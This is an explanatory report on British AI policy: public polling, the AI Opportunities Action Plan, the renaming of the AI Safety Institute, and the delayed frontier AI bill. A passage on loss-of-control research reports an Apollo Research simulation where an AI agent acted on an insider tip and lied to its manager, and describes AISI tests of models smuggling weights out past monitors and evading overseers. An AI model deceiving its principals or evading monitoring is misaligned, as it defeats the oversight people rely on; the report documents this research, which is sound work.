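Polls suggest that a law would be popular. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, surveyed 3,513 people in the UK for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Of these, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. And 88% said it was important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public.

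In January 2025, YouGov polled more than 2,000 British adults for ControlAI. It found that 87% would support a law requiring developers to prove their systems were safe before release, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans.

In both surveys, which were done before the incidents of summer 2026, people wanted the state to be able to intervene. But it is easy to support safety when a question mentions no drawback. Neither result shows how many people would still want a testing law if it meant Britain lost access to new models. ControlAI also campaigns for the laws it asked about. It would be more useful in this dispute to ask people whether they would wait three months longer for a new model, or risk not getting it, so that an independent body could test it first.

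### Foreign companies and the British market

Besides warning about lost access, Reynolds called an AI law "not something any one country could pass", in the headline of Constantin's report.

The advocates answer that Britain can still regulate sales, and it already sets safety standards for imported cars and medicines. Business Quarter notes that British organisations mostly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services. These have sellers with identifiable customers, and a regulator could order the sellers to stop supplying them.

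A condition of sale in Britain can affect what happens in a foreign laboratory. British medicines inspectors visit factories overseas, and companies that want to sell in Britain have a reason to let them in. Before approving an AI model, a regulator could similarly ask the developer to show how it contained the model during training. A developer that refused would have to give up its British sales.

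This works best against a company that wants British customers and needs to keep serving them. It is much less effective against open-weight models. Once a developer in China has published a model's weights, a criminal in Britain or abroad can run a copy without buying anything from the developer. Byrne's committee accepts that such models are difficult to control after release, and it expects their low cost to speed up adoption. A law could restrict British companies that host the models or build products on them, but it could not retrieve copies already downloaded, so the committee also wants an international convention.

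A sales ban would also not cover a foreign company that builds a dangerous system and keeps it for its own use. Britain could try threatening to block the company's other products from its market, but that would be a much bigger threat than refusing to approve one model. The advocates' argument is therefore strong for commercial releases but much weaker for work that never reaches a British customer.

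### Writing rules for a technology that keeps changing

A law can also go out of date. If Parliament wrote today's computing thresholds and tests into an Act, developers might learn to build equally capable models with less computing power before the Act came into force. The Conservatives gave this as a reason to wait, and progress has since sped up.

Byrne's committee agrees that regulation must become more flexible. Its proposed duty to prevent harm is one way to do this, because it specifies the result developers must aim for rather than a technique. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 similarly requires employers to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable, and leaves much of the detail to regulations and guidance that officials can update without a new Act.

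A general duty might leave companies unsure what to do and courts unsure what to punish. An employer usually knows what a safe ladder looks like, but developers and regulators have no such shared understanding of how to control an AI agent that can find flaws in its own test environment. Reporting and access requirements avoid much of this problem, because officials can ask what happened in an incident, or ask for a copy of the model involved, without a settled theory of AI safety.

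Delaying regulation carries risks too. In a Commons debate in December 2025, which Westminster Brief reproduces, an MP who had once worked for Ofcom recalled that Britain held back from regulating the internet in order to support innovation. The MP said large companies came to dominate it anyway, without the diversity, creativity or safety that people might have wanted. The example shows that holding back does not guarantee a competitive market, though it does not prove that early regulation would have worked better, since rules can also favour large companies.

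The committee takes the economic argument further and says that good rules would encourage people to use AI. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, and calculates from them that the economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argues that people will not adopt AI widely enough to get these benefits unless they trust it. Lavanya Rangarajan of Policy Connect, a cross-party think tank, similarly wrote after the King's Speech of May 2026 that clear regulation was "not the enemy of innovation".

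Trust probably matters to a hospital deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its records. But the OECD figures estimate what AI might add, not how much of that depends on a frontier AI law, and people already use plenty of technology they do not fully trust. The committee's argument that safety and growth can go together is reasonable, but it gives no estimate of how much growth its proposals would produce or prevent.

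### Legislating before or after a treaty

Most of these advocates also want an international agreement. The letter ControlAI published asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to pursue one, and Byrne's committee has called for evidence on a global convention in 2027. The advocates disagree with ministers about whether Britain should legislate while it negotiates.

After confirming that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had probably used AI tools, Burnham set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and getting the benefits of AI while reducing its risks. The journalist Shehab Khan replied in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) that "Principles are not laws". Independent verification is also one of the committee's demands, so the prime minister and his critics already agree on part of the aim.

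A domestic law would let Britain show other governments how verification works and find mistakes in the rules before writing them into a treaty. It might also commit Britain to rules that the United States or China would never accept. As a compromise, Parliament could pass the powers now and let ministers bring the more contentious ones into force later. The law would then already establish who could demand access to a model and who could stop its release, so ministers would not have to improvise in an emergency.

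## The case for growth first and the AI Opportunities Action Plan

People who put growth first fear that Britain will adopt AI slowly and end up buying nearly all of it from abroad. This worries them more than the release of a dangerous model, which is what people who want a testing law fear. Their main text is DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the government. Starmer endorsed it in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) on 13 January, the day it was published, and called being left behind "the far bigger risk".

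### The cost of missing out

Clifford accepted that nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years. He argued that if progress slowed, Britain would still gain from today's systems and from better computers and skills. If it continued, countries with a stake in the technology would help shape it, while the rest would live with decisions made elsewhere. He therefore thought the risks of "underinvesting and underpreparing" were much greater than the risks of doing too much, and called his programme a "crucial asymmetric bet".

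Clifford's argument is about money and readiness. If the bet fails, Britain will have some unneeded data centres and some bad investments. He did not weigh missed growth against the danger of a model that helps someone make a weapon, so a person could accept his reasoning and still want a testing law. Starmer's remark was also narrower than it sounds, because he was talking about public services that turn down new technology because of "fears of a small risk".

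Slow adoption of AI can hurt people. Starmer began his speech with Deb Kelly, a prison officer whose doctors had used AI to locate a blood clot after a stroke. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) make a similar case, noting that nearly 750,000 patients' scans in the health service went unreported for more than four weeks over the previous year. Demand for scans is growing by about 7% a year, while the number of radiologists is expected to grow by only 3.9%. Each four-week delay in starting cancer treatment raises the risk of death by around 10%.

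If AI can shorten that queue, people will die because of a year's delay. But tools that detect clots or analyse X-rays are usually specialised systems, so a law limited to frontier models need not slow them down. The medical examples are a better argument against heavy rules on all AI than against the frontier AI bill Labour promised.

Clifford said that wide adoption of AI could bring economic gains of £400 billion by 2030. This figure covers all the gains from adoption, not just those from his recommendations. He took it from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, a study by the consultancy Public First about a company that sells AI. Byrne's committee later gave the same sum, but as an upper limit and over ten years.

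Clifford also argued that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", because a country with leading companies of its own would have influence over AI's "values, safety and governance". Ministers now say that Parliament has little power over frontier developers because so few are British, and under his plan there would be more. But a government that has invested in a national champion may be reluctant to stop it from releasing a profitable model.

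### Clifford and his 50 recommendations

Clifford had already worked on the Bletchley agenda as one of two representatives Sunak appointed in 2023 to prepare the summit. *Shifting the UK's AI Focus*, from the defence and security think tank RUSI, describes him as a venture capitalist with a good reputation among start-ups. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds ambitious research for the state. Peter Kyle commissioned the plan in July 2024, the month Labour took office, according to the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). When the plan was published, Starmer gave Clifford a job in Downing Street to help implement it.

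The first 30 recommendations cover what Britain needs to build and use AI, such as computers, data, skilled people and suitable regulation. The next 19 are about getting public services and businesses to adopt it. Clifford wanted officials to look for promising tools, try them quickly on a small scale and spread the ones that worked. He also drew on a 2024 paper from the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, to suggest that the civil service pay AI specialists at least 75% of the private-sector rate.

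Three of the proposals attracted most of the money that followed.

Growth zones are areas where developers of AI data centres get faster planning decisions and help with electricity. Clifford suggested places with spare power, including former industrial towns and coastal Scotland.

The AI Research Resource is a group of publicly funded computers for researchers and start-ups. Clifford wanted its capacity to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. He expected each pound to buy about eight times as much computing by then, so the cost would rise much less. But he also assumed that the computing needed for AI would keep growing fourfold a year, or twentyfold in little more than two years. The public machines could support research and train smaller models, but could not keep pace with the frontier companies.

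The last recommendation was to create a state unit for sovereign AI, which would invest in British AI companies and offer them data, computing and help with recruitment. Clifford compared the approach with that of Japan's industry ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s. He did not think the market alone would finance a British challenger.

The growth case is therefore not an argument for a smaller state. Starmer criticised the Conservatives for wanting to "focus on safety and leave the rest to the market", but said they had been right to set up AISI.

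The plan's largest ambition was to have British champions at the frontier of AI. That ambition has since narrowed in at least one respect, because Narayan does not want to spend heavily on a frontier language model.

### Safety and regulation in the plan

*Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a change of tone from "safety and risk" to "opportunity and growth". The government's launch announcement, quoted in Global Government Forum's *UK prime minister reveals plan for AI to 'turbocharge every single element'*, supports that reading: "For too long we have allowed blockers to control the public discourse".

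The plan supported work on AI safety, so the stronger criticism that it ignored safety is wrong. Clifford listed Britain's leadership on AI safety among the strengths without which his ambitions "would not be credible". Recommendation 23 was to "continue to support and grow" AISI, including its model testing and safety research. He also wanted more money for AISI's grants to outside researchers, and better tools for checking that AI products work as their makers claim.

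Clifford also wanted rules for frontier AI, and thought the government should "act quickly" to tell developers what they would be. He wrote that one of the main aims of the rules should be to protect AISI's expertise and the trust it had earned from companies. Reynolds's later warning about lost access is related, but Reynolds was opposing a regulation, while Clifford was describing how to design one that he wanted soon.

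Clifford was less patient with existing regulators. He called Britain's "pro-innovation approach" a strength and said the government must protect people from the most significant risks without "blocking the path towards AI's transformative potential". He wanted regulators to report each year on how they had helped AI innovation. If they stayed too cautious, he said, ministers should consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". It could license trials of AI products that "override sector regulations" and would take on the liability if something went wrong.

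However, only two of the plan's 50 recommendations are mainly about safety, the one on AISI and the one on checking products. Clifford did not discuss biological weapons or loss of control, the kind of danger that governments had met at Bletchley to discuss. He presented AISI as valuable to Britain but explained little about what it was for.

Ministers were more specific in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), published the same day. They promised to consult on a law to protect people from "critical risks" in the next generation of the most powerful models, and wrote that they intended "to establish AISI as a statutory body". They gave spring 2025 as the date for both. In January 2025, Labour was therefore presenting a frontier AI law as part of its growth programme, and ministers expected it to give businesses certainty as well as protect the public.

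### The computing projects Labour cancelled and restored

Labour's first big decision on computing, in August 2024, was to cancel £1.3 billion of projects that the Conservatives had announced. Of this, £800 million was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource. The Edinburgh machine was to be Britain's first "exascale" computer, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. Ministers said that the previous government had promised the money without budgeting for it.

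Clifford had started work only weeks earlier. His review did not cover supercomputers for purposes other than AI, but he wrote that there was already a "well-established case" for them, including one at exascale. He urged the government to resolve the matter as soon as possible. In its response, DSIT extended the life of Archer2, Edinburgh's existing national supercomputer, until November 2026. In June 2025 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced £750 million for a new machine in Edinburgh, close to the sum Labour had cancelled ten months earlier.

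Labour has also committed £2 billion to expanding the country's computing capacity by 2030, which is more than it cut, though over a longer period. Sunak's Conservative government started two of the supercomputers that Labour now counts towards the plan, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, which Labour switched on in July 2025.

Labour cut funding for computing but not for AISI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it put growth ahead of safety from its first weeks.

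### Delivery by January 2026

A year after the launch, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) reported that the government had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 recommendations. This self-assessed count measures progress against what ministers had promised in reply to Clifford, which was sometimes less than he had asked for. Ministers fully agreed with 47 recommendations, but in several cases they committed only to "scope" or "explore" an idea. They also promised only to request annual reports from regulators, although Clifford wanted the government to require them.

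| Clifford's recommendation | Government's reply, January 2025 | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expand public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030 | Agreed | £2 billion committed; Isambard-AI running |
| Create AI growth zones | Agreed, starting at Culham in Oxfordshire | Five zones named |
| Support AISI and clarify how frontier models will be regulated | Agreed, with a consultation on a law and a statutory AISI | £240 million for AISI; nothing on the law or statutory status |
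| Make regulators report yearly on AI innovation | Agreed, as a request | Plans and annual reports still to come |
| Create a sovereign AI unit | Agreed | Up to £500 million; next phase due in April 2026 |

Ministers credited the five growth zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. They wrote that the next task was to take the zones "from designation to delivery", so presumably much of the investment had been promised but not yet made.

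The sovereign AI unit had started modestly. It gave £8 million to a project that collects data for drug discovery, and gave public computing time to researchers, including a Cambridge team that models materials. James Wise, a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton, was to chair the larger operation. In June 2026, Starmer also committed to buying about £400 million of specialist AI chips, partly to give British start-ups a customer (Starmer 2026, *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*).

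Adoption is easier to see in hospitals, where AI was helping to read a third of the health service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. Ministers did not report how many patients were diagnosed faster or more accurately as a result, which would test the growth case better than the number of scans.

### Test zones with relaxed rules

Clifford's idea of licences that override sector rules has become the AI Growth Lab, a proposed "sandbox", or supervised trial, in which the government would suspend particular rules so that a business could sell or use a new product. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) invited evidence on the proposal from 21 October 2025. Only 21% of British firms were using AI at the time, according to the UK government's *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*.

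Narayan told Parliament that rules on consumer safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property would be "strictly out of scope". The consumer group Which? (2025) welcomed the idea of a protected list but wanted it to include data protection, privacy and protection against discrimination. It also suggested using the trials to find where consumers needed new protections, so that a sandbox could lead to more regulation as well as less.

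The Lab would need primary legislation to suspend existing laws. Lord Holmes pointed out the need for legislation in March 2026, though he called the Lab "an excellent intervention", and asked why ministers did not bring in a single AI bill covering every sector (Hansard, 2026). In June the government launched an advisory version that did not need legislation. It helps companies to understand existing rules, according to the UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales, confirmed that this version changes no legal requirements.

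The powers to relax rules are in the Regulating for Growth Bill, which the government announced in the King's Speech of May 2026. The same speech contained no dedicated AI bill, as Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) noted. Under the UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a guide for businesses, a trial would work like this:

1. Ministers identify a law that stands in the way of a new product, and legislate to create a sandbox.
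2. Businesses apply to join, and agree the scope of the trial and its safeguards.
3. They test the product on the real market for a limited time. Officials can pause or stop the test if risks emerge.
4. If the evidence shows that the new approach is safe and effective, ministers can ask Parliament to make the change permanent.

AI is one of several uses, along with medicines, crewless ships and defence technology. The bill would also strengthen the duty on regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive, to consider growth, and let ministers give them "strategic steers" on how to do it. Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group, presented the bill to founders as a way to stop regulation "acting as a drag" on growth (Hallas, in *The King's Speech*). In Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech*, the lawyer Malcolm Dowden traced the proposals to the plan's warning about cautious regulators.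 He expected the House of Lords to object to the steers because they could weaken regulators' independence.

The government insists that the bill is "not about deregulation". Whether that is true depends on which rules ministers may suspend. Narayan listed excluded laws in 2025. The 2026 briefing notes are vaguer, referring to "protections for consumers, workers and human rights", and do not include intellectual property among the safeguards for trials. They also omit Clifford's suggestion that the state take on liability for a trial, which matters to anyone injured in one.

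Burnham's government has kept the bill. His chancellor, John Healey, said in September that the sandbox powers would be ready to use in 2027 (HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026)).

The law firm Bird & Bird's *The UK government has announced plans to introduce regulatory sandboxes* interpreted the Growth Lab as a move away from AISI. But AISI looks for dangers in frontier models, while the Lab would help companies try out products built with AI. Pre-release testing is voluntary, so a sandbox could not suspend any duty to do it. The bill could weaken other protections without affecting the Bletchley agenda.

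### Whether growth displaced safety

The best evidence that growth displaced safety is the government's handling of recommendation 23. In January 2025 ministers promised to fund AISI, consult on a law and put AISI on a statutory footing. A year later they reported the funding but didn't mention the consultation or the statutory footing. They then included a bill in the King's Speech that would relax rules for new products, but no bill that would bind frontier developers. Growth also received much more money than safety.

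The plan also gave ministers a reason not to impose rules that AI companies dislike. Starmer told frontier companies that Britain wanted to be "the best state partner for you anywhere in the world", and his government is courting OpenAI and Anthropic for offices and data centres. Both companies, however, have asked for regulation.

Other evidence suggests that ministers kept working on AI safety because they thought growth depended on it. They called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth" in the January 2026 update. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) said in June that AI would spread only if people were confident it was safe. The same week, Starmer refused to "remove the guardrails completely" and said people had to see benefits in their own communities for AI "to carry consent". These are only statements, but the £240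 million for AISI is a cost that a government interested only in growth could have avoided.

Both readings are partly right, because they fit different parts of the agenda. The government put growth ahead of the promised law, but it kept AISI, and the plan gave ministers an economic reason to do so.

That reason has limits, because people's trust in AI depends mostly on what they see. When Starmer discussed safety in June, his examples were sexual images made with the chatbot Grok and explicit pictures on children's phones. Few people would notice if a model became slightly better at helping to design a pathogen, so public confidence could stay high while that danger grew. Publicising the danger might reduce confidence. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks that this year's incidents with AI agents have already damaged trust. A government that valued safety only as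 a route to adoption would still pay for AISI's tests but might be less keen to publish an alarming result.

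## The case that the move from safety to security narrowed the agenda

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Several charities and research groups thought Labour was keeping the institute but giving up part of its purpose. They were right about bias and discrimination, which ministers explicitly excluded from its work. The institute's research on how people could lose control of AI continued and grew, although some early press coverage suggested it had stopped.

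### What Kyle added and removed

In the press release for the speech, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers announced a "new criminal misuse team" within AISI. The team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. AISI would also assess frontier models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. Ministers also said that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

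Kyle said in the same press release that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security".

In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He wanted AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which would include Chinese models that anyone can download. In a letter to Chi Onwurah the same day, Kyle (2025) also justified the change as matching "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but cited no evidence of what the public expected.

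### Which risks count as security

Neither the press release nor the statement defines "safety" or "security". Engineers often use "security" for protection against people who intend harm, and "safety" for protection against accidents. In those terms, a terrorist using AI to design a biological weapon and a fraudster using it to imitate someone's bank are both security problems. A recruitment tool that marks down women is a safety problem, because nobody has to intend the discrimination. Loss of human control would usually be a safety problem too, since it starts with a system doing something its developer did not want.

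Sunak's government used "safety" to cover a wide range of risks. Its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, said the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

Kyle described AISI's subject as "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve someone who means harm. But he also cited the warning in Yoshua Bengio's 2025 report that risks might come "from the models themselves", and said AISI would be critical to dealing with them. Kyle was therefore using "security" to mean protection from grave danger, whether or not anyone intended it, which covers loss of control but not biased decisions.

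| Risk | AISI's founding paper, November 2023 | Kyle's announcements, February 2025 | AISI's research agenda, by May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Priority | Priority | Priority, with details withheld |
| Fraud | Not named, though cybercrime was | Named, with a new team for criminal misuse | Part of the work on criminal misuse |
| Biased decisions | Priority | Excluded | Not listed |
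| Loss of human control | Priority | Missing from the press release, but in the later statement | Priority, with several teams |

Safety and security are hard to separate in practice. Breese mentions a false intelligence report, produced with AI, that could have led to war. The report was an error rather than an attack, but it matters to national security. When Britain renamed its AI institute, Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said, "We can't be secure when AI is unsafe" (MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*).

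### The objection from civil society

Many civil society groups thought the Bletchley agenda too narrow from the start. Before the 2023 summit, more than 100 trade unions, charities and academics told Sunak in an open letter that it was neglecting the harm AI was already doing and leaving out the people most affected.

AISI's original remit partly addressed these concerns. In its founding paper, the UK government listed privacy harms, psychological effects and systemic discrimination among the things AISI would test for. It also planned tools to check training data for bias, and said the tests would build on work by organisations including the Ada Lovelace Institute. Fifteen months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute protested that ministers had abandoned these issues.

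AISI had already shown that it could do this work. In February 2024 it published a study (AI Safety Institute, 2024) in which its researchers invented profiles of teenagers and asked a language model to recommend careers for them. The model played the user's friend, as some apps do. When told that a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, it recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When told that the same teenager's parents were less affluent, it recommended this 13% of the time and usually suggested historian instead. The researchers chose career advice because bias there could plausibly affect what someone earns.

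They also repeated an earlier study of image generators, using newer models. The pictures were better but the stereotypes remained, so it would be unwise to assume that bias will disappear as models improve.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the decision could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Ministers should have found this warning hard to dismiss, because they presented the new AISI as a way to raise public confidence and speed up adoption.

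Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, was more worried about training data. He said that if the government lost interest in what data AI companies use, it would be leaving those choices to "the most powerful internet platforms".

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory. It took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence, where weaknesses in the models could threaten national security. The press release describes the partnership as a way to assess risks, not to put models into military use. Still, closer work with defence and intelligence bodies could make it harder for AISI to criticise a military system in public.

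There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Testing whether a model can help someone build biological weapons requires secret knowledge, which is why the founding paper said only governments could run evaluations on national security. A university can test a released chatbot for bias without it. If AISI cannot study everything, concentrating on what others cannot do makes sense.

But outsiders can usually test a model only after its release, and they need the developer's help to examine its training data. AISI was better placed than a university or charity to get access to unreleased models and to training data. By excluding bias from AISI's work, ministers gave up the state's best chance of finding discrimination in a frontier model before the public used it.

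Some critics wanted AISI to do more to help people adopt AI. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, a statement for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Bhatti complained that ministers were "doubling down" on a focus that was already too narrow. She would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI. The unions and charities of 2023 had also thought the institute's attention to risk was too narrow, but they wanted more protection for people harmed by AI.

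### Research on loss of control

Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, wrote that AISI "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". He had good reason to think so, because the press release did not mention the subject. But Kyle's statement ten days later mentioned it, and AISI's research agenda, which the trade association techUK (2025) summarised on 6 May, describes the work on it in detail.

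In early 2024 AISI had about two dozen researchers and relied heavily on outside groups to demonstrate loss of control. One of them, Apollo Research, had built a simulation in which an AI agent managed a company's shares. The agent knew that insider trading was illegal but acted on an insider tip 70% of the time, and it often lied when its manager asked about the tip.

By May 2025 the institute had several teams of its own on the problem, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*:

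- The autonomous systems team studies whether models can escape human control. It had written 50 tasks to test the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model tries to smuggle out another model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without a monitoring system noticing.
- The control team assumes that a model may try to evade its overseers, and looks for ways to stop it from doing serious damage. It tests monitoring and other restrictions in close copies of the systems developers use.
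- The alignment team tries to prevent models from attempting harm in the first place. It began with honesty, because a deceptive model could hide other dangers, and it wants methods that would still work on superintelligence.

This programme is much broader than the one AISI described in early 2024. The change of name probably did not cause the growth, because AISI could hardly have planned and built all of this in under three months. The descriptions do not show how many people worked on each problem, but they are strong evidence that ministers had not ended the research.

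Safety work was still prominent at the AI Security Institute in 2026. Alignment, control and autonomy were three of the seven example research areas on its website, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on loss of control and another on effects on society.

In November 2026, twenty-one months after dropping "safety" from its name, AISI was advising the prime minister on the most extreme danger in its original remit, the loss of human control over AI. Burnham read MPs a letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), titled *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.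 The Prime Minister's Office reported that Burnham, citing his conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies, warned of systems that could "build themselves without human control".

### Work on social harms

Bias disappeared from the institute's stated priorities, but other research on social harms continued. The human influence team studies whether AI can manipulate people, and whether users who form emotional bonds with chatbots become easier to exploit. It also planned to examine whether AI advice on health, relationships and careers leaves people better or worse off. The 2024 bias study was also about career advice, but it examined whether richer and poorer teenagers got the same advice.

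AISI added a programme on societal resilience in 2025, after the supposed narrowing. Its researchers planned to track how people and businesses use AI, and to look for risks such as overreliance, unreliable outputs and disruption to jobs. They planned to focus on settings where people cannot necessarily "control or consent to" their exposure to AI. A study of AI in welfare offices or hospitals could easily find discrimination, but the programme's agenda does not list it as a risk to look for.

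The move away from bias had begun under the Conservatives. When AISI published its career study in February 2024, it said its next work on society would pay particular attention to "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. This gives some support to Kyle's claim that the new name reflected existing priorities. But AISI described the new studies as building on the bias work, and Kyle's exclusion of bias made it much harder for researchers to return to the subject.

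Ministers had no immediate answer when Meyer asked who would monitor bias instead. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that his department was addressing bias through two other programmes. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports people developing ways to reduce bias and discrimination, while the department's work on AI assurance is meant to help organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. Both could help a company build or buy a fairer system, but neither, as Kyle described it, would test an unreleased frontier model for discrimination. Burnham has since abolished the department, so another part of government is now responsible for whatever remains of that work.

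Kyle's promise that AISI's work would not change was therefore wrong about bias but closer to the truth about the rest, since the institute kept its main subjects and added to them.

### Whether Kyle chose the name to suit Washington

Many observers linked the new name to the Trump administration. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) described it as part of an effort to align with the United States. Meyer thought Britain was "falling into lockstep" with Trump. UKAuthority reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute connected the change with Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration three days earlier. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) later called the two decisions a "sharp turn".

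The timing supports this case, because JD Vance, the US vice-president, had already told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Axios (2025) quoted this alongside a similar line from Kyle, who called AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress". Ministers also had a motive for the change, because AISI depends on the goodwill of American companies and officials for early access to models.

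Freedom of speech was not among the evaluation priorities in AISI's founding paper, so a promise not to focus on it would have ended little or no research. The promise makes more sense as reassurance to people, including some in Washington, who suspected that "AI safety" was a cover for censorship.

This evidence is all circumstantial. None of these accounts quotes a British official saying the government changed the name to please the Americans, and Kyle gave Parliament other reasons. Britain was not copying an American name either. In late May 2025 the Trump administration was considering calling its own testing body the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). It dropped "safety" only in June, when it chose the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

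AISI's research is also hard to explain as an attempt to please Vance. A government that mainly wanted to please him would have cut the work on loss of control, the part of AI safety most concerned with dangers that had not yet happened. Kyle kept it and told Parliament that Britain could not "afford to ignore" such risks. American politics probably influenced how he described the institute, and may explain why he ruled out work on bias so publicly, but it had much less visible effect on the rest of AISI's work.

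## Why the promised frontier AI bill has not been introduced

Labour promised a law for frontier developers eight months before it won power, and its ministers were still promising one a year after the election. They then enlarged the planned bill, left it out of the King's Speech and explored a smaller version that did not lead to a bill. Since October 2026 they have offered possible changes to a cyber security bill instead. Ministers' explanations for the delay have changed over time, so the dates of these events are often better evidence of their reasons than their speeches are.

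### From Bletchley to the manifesto

Labour first made the promise on 2 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit closed. Sunak had said he would not "rush" to regulate AI, although he accepted that it would probably need binding rules. Peter Kyle, then the shadow technology secretary, said this was "not good enough" and called Sunak an "inaction man". According to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023), Labour planned to require companies to report before they trained any model above a certain capability level and to carry out safety tests under independent oversight.

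By February 2024 Kyle was promising a statutory code. According to *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* by Deniston, Edwards and Bond, this version would also have required companies to share their test data with the government.

Kyle explained the plan again at London Tech Week in June, three weeks before the election. He said Labour would keep AISI and "put it on a statutory footing". *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* (Davies, 2024) quotes him as saying that the aim was to "legislate the standards that are already in the voluntary code", which Labour did not want to disrupt. The proposal was modest, because companies had already promised to cooperate on testing and the law would hold them to that promise.

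The manifesto was shorter and sounded tougher. Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted by Computer Weekly. In the same sentence, it promised to ban sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour has since acted on deepfakes but has not kept its promise of binding regulation.

### The King's Speech of July 2024

Press reports had led people to expect an AI bill in Labour's first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024. Instead, the King said that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", which would "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful" models. *The King's Speech 2024* (Prime Minister's Office, 2024) gives the name of a bill in square brackets beside many of the promised laws, but not beside the sentence on AI, which comes straight after the Employment Rights Bill.

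The background notes gave no details either. Deniston and colleagues thought that ministers had perhaps not had time to work them out, which was plausible because the government was only twelve days old. But the new wording was also harder to break than a promise of binding regulation, because ministers could reach the next election without any and still say they were seeking the appropriate legislation.

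### What the narrow bill would have required

The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had planned a short bill that would have required companies to hand their large models to AISI for testing.

That would have given AISI more than the test data Kyle had talked about in opposition. With test data, officials can check how a company interpreted its own tests, but cannot see what the company failed to test. With the model itself, AISI could design its own tests and try to break the safeguards. It already does this for companies that agree to it, and the bill would have required companies to allow it.

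The plan had a large gap because it would have required companies to hand over models without creating a power to stop their release. Ministers published no draft, so it is unclear how early a company would have had to hand over a model or what penalty it would have faced for refusing. Of the ten gaps that Liam Byrne's committee identified in November 2026, the 2024 bill would clearly have closed only the one on access to models.

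Access is the part of the Bletchley agenda that has caused ministers the most trouble. A legal duty to provide access might not have prevented the American delay in the summer of 2026, since a company could have faced conflicting demands from British law and its own government. But with such a duty, Britain would not have had to rely on goodwill alone.

### How the bill slipped in 2025

Donald Trump won the US presidential election on 5 November 2024. That month, Kyle was still promising to legislate within a year, and in January 2025 ministers promised to consult on the law in the spring.

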